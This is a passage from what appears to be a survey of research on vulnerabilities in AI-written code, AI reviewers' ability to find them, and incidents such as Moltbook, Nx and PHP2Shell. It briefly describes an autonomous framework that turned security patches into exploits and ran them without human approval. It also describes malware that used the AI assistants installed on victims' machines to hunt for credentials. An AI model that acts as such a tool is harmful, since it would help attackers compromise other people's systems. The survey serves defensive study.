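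The scanner CodeQL found at least one flaw with a CWE number in 861 of the remaining 7,117 files, or 12.1%. This rate is far below the failure rates in controlled tests, where every task offers a chance to make a particular mistake. CodeQL will also have missed some flaws of omission.

The rate varied more by language than by tool:

| Language | ChatGPT | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 16.2% | 18.5% |
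| JavaScript | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| TypeScript | 2.5% | 7.1% |

The comparison between tools is weak for TypeScript because the Copilot figure is based on two flawed files out of the 28 that the scanner could read. The study had too few files from the two other tools to compare them. The pattern for Python and JavaScript is clearer, but it doesn't show that Python itself is less safe. People may use the two languages for different jobs, and CodeQL applies different checks to each language. Some of its Python warnings were about programs failing to close files or connections, which often causes reliability problems rather than break-ins.

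Schreiber and Tippe also recommend tools for particular languages based on the number of lines per flaw, but these figures don't match their totals. They report one flaw per 1,739 lines for Copilot's Python, the best result in that language. Their totals of 38,697 lines and 238 flaws give one per 163 lines, which is worse than ChatGPT's one per 229.

The researchers acknowledge that people who credit an AI in a comment may not be typical. They may be students, beginners or unusually careful about documentation. The study also treats everything after the comment as AI-written, although a person may have written some of it. The median distance from the comment to the first flaw was 43 lines. The files are now nearly three years old and come from tools that mostly answered questions or completed lines, not from agents that build whole applications.

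### Vibe-coded applications on the public internet

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined whole applications that were open to the public. They started with 74,800 GitHub repositories containing traces of Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. They discarded tutorials and very small or very large projects, then kept only those whose first commit carried an AI mark. AI-marked commits also had to make up at least 90% of a project's commits and contribute at least 90% of its lines. This left 9,041 applications, with medians of 8,254 lines of code and about eight days between the first and last commit.

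About 96% were web applications, and 984 of those were live on the internet. The researchers randomly chose 200 of the live applications and had AI agents inspect each four times, using different combinations of models and instructions. The agents produced 11,150 reports. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 2,125 possible flaws that AI-marked commits had introduced. Another AI agent checked whether a visitor's input could reach each flaw and tried a harmless probe on the live site. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed the 1,287 that remained and kept only those both judged exploitable.

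They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 182 of the 200 applications (91%) had at least one. Reviewers rated about two thirds of the flaws as high or critical in severity. The most common types were:

| Type of flaw | Number found | Share of applications affected |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 64% |
| Injection | 199 | 54% |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 36.5% |
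| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 36.5% |

Broken access control means people can see or do things they shouldn't, often because the program never checks their permissions. Injection includes SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Authentication failures are mistakes in establishing who a user is. One application had a login page that asked for a password but never checked it. The AI had left a note in the code to add the check later, but nobody did. In another application, the AI protected a new set of functions with a secret key but left 11 older ones open.

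Deng and colleagues traced 63% of the flaws to gaps in knowledge, where neither the AI nor the user recognised what security required. Another 23% came from putting a working demonstration or a quick repair ahead of security, and 13.5% from forgetting a requirement as the project grew. The researchers assigned these categories by reading code and comments, so the categories are better evidence of what went wrong than of why the model did it.

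This is the strongest evidence that AI-written flaws reach live software, because the researchers confirmed them on running sites. Two outside security researchers inspected 20 of the applications without seeing the results and found nothing the original process had missed. The study is weaker evidence about vibe coding in general, because it covers only two tools and only people who published their source code and left the AI marks in place.

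The study also has no comparison group of human-written applications. Deng and colleagues list their results beside industry figures in which broken access control affects only 3.74% of applications, but they warn that the methods and applications differ too much for a direct comparison. A fair baseline would be small web applications written by inexperienced human programmers and given the same four inspections, which many of them would probably fail too.

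The 91% here is a share of applications with thousands of lines each, while the 12% in Schreiber and Tippe's study is a share of files averaging about 160 lines, so the two figures don't contradict each other. The order reverses per line of code. Deng and colleagues found 0.41 confirmed vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, while Schreiber and Tippe's totals give about 3.4 scanner findings per 1,000. Scanner findings aren't equivalent to confirmed vulnerabilities, so neither comparison shows which code is safer.

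The most common flaws also depend on the method. Wang and colleagues attributed only 9.6% of AI-labelled flaws to access control, but access control flaws were the largest group in the live applications. This may be because such flaws in small websites seldom get a CVE entry, or because the unreliable detector distorted the 9.6% figure.

Deng and colleagues report types of flaw that recur widely, but they did not compare the flawed code across applications. They also cite a 2025 CVE entry for weak database access rules across sites built with Lovable. This entry is better evidence that flaws repeat in real software than Wang and colleagues' claim about templates, but it covers only one service, and the sites may have shared that service's standard setup.

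### The Vibe Security Radar

Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar, the project behind the count of 74 AI-linked vulnerabilities, starts from known flaws and looks for the commits that introduced them. For example, a repair to a SQL injection flaw in a library's surname search would replace the line that pasted the surname into a database command. The Radar's software finds the repair and uses git blame to identify the commit that last changed the old line. It then checks that commit for the signatures of about 40 AI tools. If it finds one, an AI model is used to assess from the repair whether the commit introduced the flaw or only moved or reformatted the line.

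The Vibe Security Radar methodology page acknowledges that both git blame and the AI model can be wrong. Git blame is also less suited to flaws caused by missing code, because if the fix adds a missing password check, there may be no faulty line to trace.

Georgia Tech SSLab, which runs the public dashboard *Vibe Security Radar*, found six cases in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. The dashboard's total had reached 78 by 24 March, of which 43 were high or critical in severity. The project does not appear to have published a later count.

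Part of the rise came from OpenClaw, an open-source project that relies heavily on vibe coding. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that OpenClaw accounted for about 20 of the confirmed cases, and it also accounted for five of the ten most recent entries on the dashboard. AI-written code was also becoming more common. Khosravani and Mockus found that the share of AI-marked commits rose fourfold between December and March, while cases rose almost sixfold between January and March. The two sets of projects differ, and flaws take time to surface, but the rise in cases could have happened without AI-written code becoming less secure.

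Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times the confirmed count, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. He bases this on projects like OpenClaw, which has more than 300 security advisories but has had most of its AI signatures removed. The true number for that project would be about 15 times the confirmed one if AI had caused all 300, but people may have caused some of them. OpenClaw is also not a typical project, because it is known for vibe coding and missing signatures. The estimate is an informed guess and is not based on a random sample.

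The count also can't show which tool is safest, because a tool that is easier to trace will have more of its vulnerabilities counted. Suppose two tools each introduce 100 vulnerabilities. If one signs every commit and the other signs 5% of them, the Radar would find up to 100 cases for the first and about five for the second. Claude Code, which appears most often in the Radar's data, "always leaves a signature", according to Zhao, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave none. Claude Code's wide use would also raise its total.

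According to Georgia Tech, Zhao's group hopes to solve this by training models to recognise AI-written code from its style, including how it names variables and handles errors. Horikawa and colleagues' results suggest this will be difficult, especially for short commits.

The Radar also doesn't show that AI-written code is unusually safe. Its 78 cases are less than 0.2% of the 46,831 advisories the project scanned, a much smaller share than AI's share of recent commits. But only 24% of those advisories came with a repair that the Radar could trace, and many concern code that people wrote before coding agents existed. Zhao told The Register, in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, that the code in the other cases was not necessarily human-written, only that his team could not detect AI in it.

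### Worse per line or only more plentiful

The most direct comparison between AI and human commits favours AI. Khosravani and Mockus checked who had made the last commit to a faulty file before a person repaired it. If AI commits caused bugs as often as other commits, they would precede repairs in proportion to their number. Claude Code's commits preceded repairs 0.33 times as often as expected. The ratios for two other agents, OpenHands and Aider, were 0.38 and 0.56. Projects also reverted Claude Code's commits less often than people's (1.1% compared with 1.6%), but they reverted OpenHands' commits more often than people's.

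This is evidence against the idea that AI-written code is always buggier, but the study has limitations. The previous commit to a file is not always the one that caused the bug. The researchers checked 357 cases with a more precise method and almost always got the same answer about whether AI or a person was responsible, but fewer than ten of those cases involved AI. They also counted only repairs by people, so a bug that an agent wrote and later fixed doesn't appear in the results. More than half of Claude Code's commits mentioned fixing bugs. The study covered bugs in general, most of which have nothing to do with security.

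Most studies of security in AI-written changes don't compare them with human-written ones. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.53% of AI-written pull requests that drew no discussion left the number of vulnerabilities in a project unchanged, but many changes, such as those to a page's colours, don't affect security whoever writes them. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found insecure patterns in 5,142 AI-marked commits across 1,643 repositories. These patterns made up 4.7% of all the problems its scanners found in such commits, and most of the rest was merely untidy code. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that even some pull requests about security added flaws by unsafely joining pieces of text to build database queries or system commands.

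Researchers count unmarked AI-written code as human, which makes a fair comparison harder every year. Suppose AI-written code has two flaws per 1,000 lines and human-written code has one. If 30% of the code counted as human is AI-written, human code will appear to have 1.3 flaws per 1,000 lines, and AI-written code will look about 1.5 times as flawed rather than twice. Horikawa and colleagues found signs that this mixing has begun. In the same projects, the median size of commits without an AI signature stayed at 16 changed lines between 2020–21 and 2023–24, then rose to 21 after agents became widely available. Unmarked AI is an obvious possible cause, though people may also have changed how they work.

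The age of the code also affects how many of its flaws have been found. People have had up to ten years to find a flaw in a ten-year-old program, but less than two to find one in most agent-written code. A fair study would match AI-written and human-written code by age, purpose and exposure to attackers, then inspect both equally thoroughly. No published study of public code has done this for vulnerabilities, so it is still unknown whether AI-written code is less secure per line.

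The quantity of code, by contrast, has clearly grown. GitHub's monthly commits rose sixfold in a year to 7.4 billion, an increase that Tom's Hardware attributes to AI in *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. Even if the number of flaws per commit had halved over that year, the commits would have introduced three times as many flaws each month. Much of this code never reaches the public, since only about 11% of the vibe-coded applications in Deng and colleagues' collection had a working public address. But Lovable says its users alone were creating more than 100,000 applications a day in early 2026. If even 1% of them went live, that would add more than 1,000 applications to the internet every day.

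## Tests of how well AI finds flaws in AI-written code

The claimed loop requires AI to be good at finding vulnerabilities, and to find them with less effort in AI-written code than in other code. A separate question is whether a model is better or worse at finding flaws in its own code than in another model's. This matters to anyone who has the same assistant write and check a program.

### Finding flaws in established software

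DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the largest public test, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together they found 54 and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found only 37% of the planted flaws. The finalists' systems also found 18 real flaws that were already in the programs. Each task cost about $152 on average.

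Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tried fuzzing on the same programs to see how much of this needed AI. Fuzzing is an older technique that runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it misbehave. It found 34 of the 63 flaws under ideal laboratory conditions. The finalists found 22 that fuzzing missed, which the researchers attribute largely to language models. However, 15 of those 22 were in tasks that pointed the systems to a recent change in the code, which left much less to search. The teams' scores are a poor guide to skill because several systems crashed or stalled during the contest.

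After the contest, the finalists began searching software in everyday use, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each donated $350,000 in credits for teams to use their models in the final. Anthropic also searched open-source software with its Claude Opus 4.6 model and had confirmed more than 500 serious flaws by February 2026, according to SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*. The 271 Firefox fixes followed in April.

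*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares models from all three companies on the same 150 code samples, 78 with a flaw and 72 without.

| Model | Flawed samples detected (of 78) | Clean samples wrongly flagged (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 24 |

The models that detected the most flaws also raised many false alarms. The paper argues for models that specialise in security. One such model, SuperIntel Defense-LLM, raised the fewest false alarms (7) while detecting 66 flaws.

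People wrote most of the established software in which AI has found flaws, and the contest's organisers created most of the planted flaws by hand. These results therefore show that AI is good at finding vulnerabilities in general, but not that it finds them more easily in AI-written code.

### AI-written and human-written code compared

The most direct comparison, from OpenAI, points against the loop. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an AI reviewer that checks proposed code changes, some written by people and some by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The researchers collected bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then measured how many the new reviewer also found. It consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. When the researchers let it do less reasoning, its performance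 also fell faster on Codex's code.

In everyday use, people changed the code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex. The reviewer may have been wrong more often about Codex's code, or people may have been more willing to ignore comments on code they hadn't written. OpenAI concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both.

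This evidence has important limits. It covers bugs of all kinds, not just vulnerabilities, and the human and AI changes did different jobs. The test leaves out bugs that the earlier reviewer missed, so it can't show whether human or AI code contains more of them. The reviewer and Codex also used the same underlying model. If AI-written code was harder for the reviewer to check, that could be because an AI wrote it or because the reviewer's own model did.

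Other studies have tested AI reviewers only on AI-written code. Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, examined 2,315 pieces of code that developers had obtained from GPT models in ordinary use, and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities with scanners and manual checks. GPT-4.1 detected 46 of them, GPT-5 detected 44 and Claude Opus 4.1 detected 45. Similar tests in October 2024 had a success rate of only about 50%. The three scores are too close to suggest that GPT models are better or worse than Claude at checking GPT's code, though older GPT models wrote that code. Because the list of flaws started with scanner warnings, the study can't show how AI handles flaws that scanners miss.

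Livshits (2026) writes in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that there is "every reason to expect" AI to find flaws in generated code as it does in human-written code. The expectation is reasonable, but Livshits doesn't test it.

An AI attacker's success on AI-written and human-written code could also differ because the two contain different kinds of flaws. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that AI-written code was structurally simpler than human-written code and had different flaws. In Python and Java, AI-written code more often triggered security warnings, especially about injection and insecure settings. In C, human-written code had more serious memory errors. An AI attacker that was better at finding injection flaws than memory errors would therefore do better on AI-written code, even if each injection flaw was equally easy to find in both.

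Attackers also gain if AI-written programs have more flaws, even if each flaw is no easier to find. Suppose an attacker finds half of all flaws in any program. If AI-written programs average four flaws and human-written ones average two, the attacker will find an average of two flaws per AI-written program and one per human-written program.

No published study has tested the same AI attacker on matched AI-written and human-written programs. To do so, researchers would have experienced programmers and several models build the same features in the same languages. They would identify each program's flaws with security tests written in advance, so that the list did not depend on what an AI reviewer noticed. They would then give each AI attacker the same budget for every program, without revealing who wrote it, and record the confirmed flaws, the false alarms and the cost. *The Illusion of Safety*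 (2026) covers part of this design by comparing human and AI solutions to the same C++ tasks, but it uses verification tools instead of AI attackers.

### Whether a model can find its own flaws

A model could plausibly be especially good at finding flaws in its own code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* found that AI-written code remained more predictable than human-written code even after removing the names and values that programmers choose. A model might therefore recognise the patterns it tends to produce, including the faulty ones. The Technion team predicted hidden flaws from visible features, which shows that such patterns exist.

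It is also plausible that a model would overlook its own flaws. If it wrote a flaw because it misunderstood something, it will probably still misunderstand it when reviewing the code. An attacker using that model would miss the flaw, which would weaken the loop. A developer who relied on the model to check its own work would miss it too, and would be in a worse position than the attacker, who can try a different model.

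Models sometimes seem to recognise their own code, but *Style, Not Self* (2026) suggests that they are responding to its style. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek chose Haiku's solution in 63% to 64% of the same pairs. Much of the difference came from a preference for code with written explanations. After the researchers standardised the code's style, no model significantly favoured its own code. Recognising a familiar style would not necessarily help a model notice a missing security check.

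In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) showed each of 89 flawed programs to whichever of five AI models had written it and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 (79%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own, and GPT-4o 12 of 18. All five models were old by late 2026. Blain and Noiseux run Cobalt AI, a company whose tool uses mathematical proof to show that some input will trigger a flaw.

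The result is less impressive than it looks, because Blain and Noiseux included no secure programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. An earlier test shows that some models do roughly this. In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) concluded that most of 20 models were good at identifying vulnerable code, but 477 of the 531 programs in their test were vulnerable. The two highest-scoring models each had an F1 score (which combines the share of flaws found with the share of warnings that were correct) of 94.64, exactly what a model would get by calling all 531 programs vulnerable. One of the two named the right type of flaw less than 4% of the time.

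Blain and Noiseux also didn't ask the models to review each other's code, so their test can't show whether authorship made a difference. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) came closer to that comparison in *SPLASH*. They had 11 openly available models write several answers to each of 899 requests. Where some working answers were secure and others weren't, they tested whether a reviewing model could pick a secure one. Random choice picked a secure answer 54% of the time, models reviewing their own answers did so 67.5% of the time, and a single outside reviewer, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, did so 74.3% of the time.

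The outside reviewer's advantage seems to come mostly from its greater ability. It beat the smallest model's self-review by 34 percentage points, but that of a model about its own size by only three. Its results hardly changed when the researchers left out programs it had written. At finding the faulty line, two smaller models did better on their own code than the outside reviewer did, one by 60% to 45%. This fits the idea that a model can recognise its own patterns, but most of the other models did worse than the outside reviewer. The self-review test did not include the leading commercial models.

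For 86% of the insecure programs that worked, the same model's other answers to the request under the same settings were all insecure too. Choosing between answers can't help in these cases. Asking an assistant to try again will therefore often reproduce the flaw, and agreement between several attempts doesn't show that the code is safe.

A smaller experiment compared a model's review of its own work with reviews by other companies' models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 create 30 pieces of work, ten of them code, and plant five errors in each. Claude then reviewed them in a new conversation, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. In the code, GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors than Claude (40% compared with 37%), but a larger share of Claude's reports matched a planted error (47% compared with 36%). Song did not test whether these differences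 could be due to chance.

One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Claude and GPT-5.4 also missed more of the same errors than chance would predict. In the runs that Song combined, Claude found 56 errors on its own and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their results had been independent, the two would have found about 96 together.

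Song's experiment is a weak test of whether Claude overlooks its own mistakes, because Claude planted the errors on request. The errors were also of many kinds, most unrelated to security, and a matching program decided which ones each reviewer had found.

To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers would need several models to review their own and each other's code. The following figures are invented to show how the comparison works:

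| Reviewer | Flaws found in model A's code | Flaws found in model B's code |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% |
| Model B | 75% | 80% |

Model A finds 10 percentage points fewer of the flaws in its own code than in model B's. Model B also finds five points fewer in A's code than in its own. A's flaws therefore seem to be harder for any reviewer to find, so a blind spot for its own code would explain only part of A's gap. The five-point difference between the two gaps is the combined effect of both models reviewing their own work, or 2.5 points each if they are equally affected.

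Switching models won't help if they all miss the same flaws. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* reports that some samples were too hard for all the models it tested, and that all of them raised false alarms about some harmless code. These shared failures limit what both defenders and attackers can find with the same models.

### Why writing and recognising a flaw differ

Rahman and colleagues give the example of a program that stores passwords in scrambled form. A safe program adds random text, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it, so that two people with the same password have different entries. A model may leave out the salt when asked to write such a program, yet identify the omission when asked to review the finished code.

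One reason is that the two requests set different goals. A request for a feature leads the model towards code that works, and much of the code it has learned from works without being secure. A request for a security review asks it to look for what could go wrong. The reviewer also sees the complete program, while the writer produces it piece by piece and each choice limits the next. Checking can also be easier because a reviewer needs to find only one flaw to reject a program, whereas the writer has to get everything right.

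Models can write insecure code even when they consider security while writing it. *SecReason* (2026) found that models that reason in text before answering drafted code early in their reasoning. Even among answers whose reasoning mentioned security, between 5% and 61% failed the security tests, depending on the model and the test set. Blain and Noiseux found that an instruction to follow good security practice reduced the share of flawed programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. The one-sentence reminder in Wu and colleagues' tests of newer models helped much more, so the gap between considering security and writing secure code may be narrowing.

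Models also review code less well in the same conversation in which they wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated the same code as safer in that conversation than in a new one, especially when they had actually written it. The problem extends beyond code. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own answers that they corrected in someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that the average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5% across 14 openly available models.

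This bias weakens an assistant's review of its own code but does not make the code any safer from attack. An attacker, even one using the same model, starts without the conversation in which the assistant wrote the code. Developers can get the same advantage by starting a new conversation before asking for a review. This precaution takes little effort, although in Song's data the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

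Some flaws survive both writing and review because the necessary information is missing. If nobody has said which library staff may see a reader's borrowing history, a reviewer can't tell whether a page that shows it to all staff is a mistake. Scanners also tend to miss omissions. In Rahman and colleagues' study, they raised a relevant warning about only 15% of the insecure programs and about 12% of the secure ones.

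### Checking and fixing before release

Developers can run the same searches as attackers, and can run them before anyone else sees the code. In October 2025, OpenAI's AI reviewer was checking more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company. AI review would matter most for vibe-coded software, which may get no other review. Kahn and Hastings used an AI reviewer in their study because they thought people without programming expertise would probably use one too.

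False alarms limit what such reviews can achieve, especially when flaws are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 functions, of which 100 contain a flaw, and a model performs as Codex 5.3 did in the test of 150 samples. It would correctly flag about 82 of the flawed functions but also about 1,510 of the others, so only one warning in 20 would be real. If each warning took ten minutes to check, finding those 82 flaws would take more than 260 hours. In the test, a much larger share of the warnings were real because more than half of the samples were flawed.

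Attackers can accept more false alarms in order to find more flaws, because they can often dismiss a false alarm by trying the attack, and a single success may be all they need. Defenders want to find every flaw but may have to investigate every warning. OpenAI made its code reviewer raise fewer false alarms so that developers wouldn't ignore it, and accepted that it would miss more bugs.

Automatic proof can remove much of this work. In the AI Cyber Challenge, systems could show that a flaw was real by supplying an input that triggered it, and most teams' submissions of this kind were more than 80% accurate. A flaw is harder to prove when the program shows information to the wrong person instead of crashing, because someone first has to decide who should be allowed to see it. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* points out that reading the source code also can't reveal how a company has configured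 the finished system.

Justin Cappos, who helped develop the challenge's format, said the tools had done better than expected but that many AI-generated bug reports were "junk", according to NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*. Volunteers often have to sort through these reports. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, stopped paying for vulnerability reports, in order to discourage poor ones.

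A correct report doesn't protect users until they install a fix. SRLabs, which sells security audits by human experts, describes a public message Joe Malcolm posted in February 2026 about Anthropic's 500 findings. Of the three that Anthropic had described as examples, none appeared to have a CVE number, and the fixes for two were not yet in a release. Malcolm wondered whether the maintainers considered the flaws less important than Anthropic did. Three examples are too few to establish what happened to the other findings, but they illustrate why a count of findings is a poor measure of improved security.

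AI can also help with repairs. In Sami's study, the three models repaired between 42 and 44 of the 56 flaws. *Secure Coding with AI* still relied on people to check the results. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, an account of the research, describes manual checking of scanner warnings as its main bottleneck. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) tested repairs based on scanner warnings. Livshits reports that models good at following instructions did better when another model first explained the warning, but also cites research in which GPT-4o often introduced new vulnerabilities while repairing its own code.

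Organisations may also be slow to use the tools. Theori, which came third in the AI Cyber Challenge, had agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure when Cybersecurity Dive interviewed its researcher Tyler Nighswander in 2026. Some operators thought their own staff were enough, while others wanted help but couldn't get permission.

A review that finds nothing is only weak evidence of safety. Livshits argues that the reviewer may not have reached the flawed part of the program, and that an attacker with more money or a better model may get there. Models are also improving quickly, so code that passes every check today may not withstand the models that attackers have next year. Developers would have to repeat their reviews for as long as the software stayed in use, which is unlikely for unmaintained vibe-coded applications.

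## Reported attacks on AI-written software

Attackers now use AI against real systems, but reports of their attacks rarely establish whether AI wrote the flawed code. To judge whether an incident supports the claimed feedback loop, it helps to know whether AI wrote the flaw, whether the attacker used AI to find or exploit it, and whether it mattered that other programs shared the flaw. None of the best-documented cases is known to meet all three conditions.

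### An automated attacker that learns from patches

A security patch reveals roughly where a flaw was, because anyone can compare the code before and after it. Attackers can then target users who have not installed the patch. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers who had delegated this work to AI.

*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found a framework called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. The framework used several language models to compare the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote code to exploit it and ran that code without waiting for a person. The server also held data taken from victims. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment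 and education websites. Two months earlier, Google had reported no sign of fully autonomous attacks of this kind.

Riley does not name the web applications or establish whether people or AI wrote their flaws. The framework needs an application whose developers publish patches and whose users are slow to install them. A small vibe-coded booking system has one copy and no public patches, so exploit_agent would have nothing to compare. The framework could still reach such a site through a popular component it is built on, and popular applications may also contain recent AI-written code.

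Google's researchers think attackers may find it more efficient to use AI to exploit patched flaws than to search for unknown ones. If so, widely used software is the better target, whether a person or an AI wrote it, because one exploit works against everyone who has not updated. When a coding assistant repeats a flaw in separate programs, attackers cannot use this approach until someone has found and described the pattern.

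Riley also reports on two flaws in PaperCut, a printer management product. Attackers were already exploiting them in late August 2026, before their public disclosure. Within a day of the disclosure, security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, the security company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations and probably relied on AI-written exploits. AI seems to have helped attackers move quickly once the flaws were public, but that does not show that AI found the flaws or wrote the code that contained them.

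### Vibe-coded services that exposed user data

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that AI had written all of its code. Within days, the security company Wiz found that outsiders could read and change the site's database because it lacked rules about who could see or change which records. The database held private messages, about 1.5 million access keys for agents and some 35,000 email addresses. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz.

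Moltbook is an unusually clear case of AI authorship because its founder volunteered that AI wrote it. It is weaker evidence about AI attackers. Wiz's researchers said they found the problem by browsing the site like ordinary users, and there is no public evidence that criminals found it first. When people can find a flaw within minutes, AI gives an attacker little extra advantage on a single site. It would help more with checking thousands of small sites that no human attacker would bother to visit.

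A scan of applications built with Lovable suggests what such a search might find. In spring 2025, the software developer Matt Palmer checked 1,645 applications from Lovable's public showcase. In 170 of them, about 10%, the database rules were missing or too weak to keep outsiders from the data. The CVE entry that Deng and colleagues cite came from this scan. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor, so he had an interest in the result. Lovable disputed the entry, arguing that each customer was responsible for protecting their own application's data.

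The repetition clearly mattered here, because the same check worked on 170 separate applications. But the model may not have caused it. Lovable's applications typically connected to the same outside database service in the same way, so the service's standard setup could have produced the same weakness whichever model wrote the rest. The cause affects the remedy, because a company can change a standard setup for every new application at once, whereas a model's habit may survive a change of settings.

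Moltbook used the same database service and lacked the same kind of rules, which fits the idea that the same mistakes recur in AI-built software. But people left cloud databases open to the public long before AI wrote code, and Palmer's scan included no human-written applications for comparison.

### The compromise of Nx

In August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a tool that many programmers use to build and test software. Anyone who installed one of these versions also installed malware that searched their computer for passwords and access keys, then posted them publicly on GitHub. The attack drew wide attention because the malware tried to use AI assistants already installed on the computer in the search.

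This use of AI came after the break-in. The attackers had got in through an automated task that ran when someone proposed a change to Nx's code. The task treated text from that person as part of a command, the same kind of mistake as in the library's surname box. This let the attackers reach the key that Nx's maintainers used to publish new versions.

The case would count as an attack on AI-written code only if there were good evidence that an assistant wrote the faulty task, and the malware's use of assistants is not evidence of that. The attackers also exploited one project and reached its users through a package they all trusted, whereas the loop predicts that attackers will find the same flaw in many projects. Attackers who register package names that models invent also try to reach many users through a package they trust.

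### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language and the software that runs programs written in it. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that about 70% of websites use PHP. In October 2026, PHP's developers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run their own code on a website's server. The flaws were more than a decade old, so they predate AI coding assistants.

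One of the flaws had been partly known since 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs of it while fixing a different problem, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The flaw lay in how PHP handles running out of memory. Nobody had found a practical way to exploit it, and the security team could not agree on a fix because each option risked breaking other software or creating new problems. The Foundation, which funds much of the work on PHP, has since called the delay a "structural failure".

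The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on July 30, 2026, and Whittaker credits AI with helping the firm develop working exploits. On August 11, Calif reported that attackers could use the old memory problem to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and Wiz found another way to exploit it two weeks later.

AI helped to turn a weakness that experts had set aside into an emergency. The same could happen with AI-written code, where a flaw flagged by a scanner may look harmless today but prove exploitable when someone applies a better model. The two reports, made on the same day, also fit Chauvin's expectation that AI will lead different searchers to find the same flaws more often. The reports are not fully independent evidence, since Calif was working within an OpenAI programme and both reporters may have used similar models.

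The first known attempts to exploit the flaws came on October 17, four days before the patches, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Whittaker notes that the attackers could have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

The PHP Foundation had worked privately with the largest web hosts so that they could prepare. On October 20 the catalogue numbers of the two flaws began circulating online, and PHP released the patches the next day. Government agencies and media organisations were among those that took websites offline. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that these closures were precautions and do not show that anyone had hacked the sites.

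The early evidence of attacks came mostly from decoys, servers that researchers set up to attract and record attacks, and not from the mass break-ins many people had expected. By October 26 one laboratory's decoys and monitoring equipment had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Of those addresses, 171 had gone beyond probing and were sending code. Another researcher recorded 35 successful attacks, but on decoys deliberately set up to favour the attacker. The lack of mass break-ins does not mean the flaws were harmless, because the security company Trail of Bits said it had an unreleased exploit that worked under ordinary conditions.

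Reports of successful attacks followed, but the evidence has large gaps. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed exploitation, but that its extent remained unclear. GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks by October 29, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Greig also reports an allegation by the security company Dream that a Chinese attacker had compromised servers affiliated with the US government. The attacker reportedly entered through firewall software that contained PHP, then used a separate Linux flaw to gain full control. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) puts the number of servers at 25 and describes the exploit as AI-assisted.

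If Dream is right, an AI-assisted attacker exploited a flaw in shared code written by people. The case also shows how far shared code can spread. An organisation without a PHP website could still be exposed because a supplier had built PHP into a firewall.

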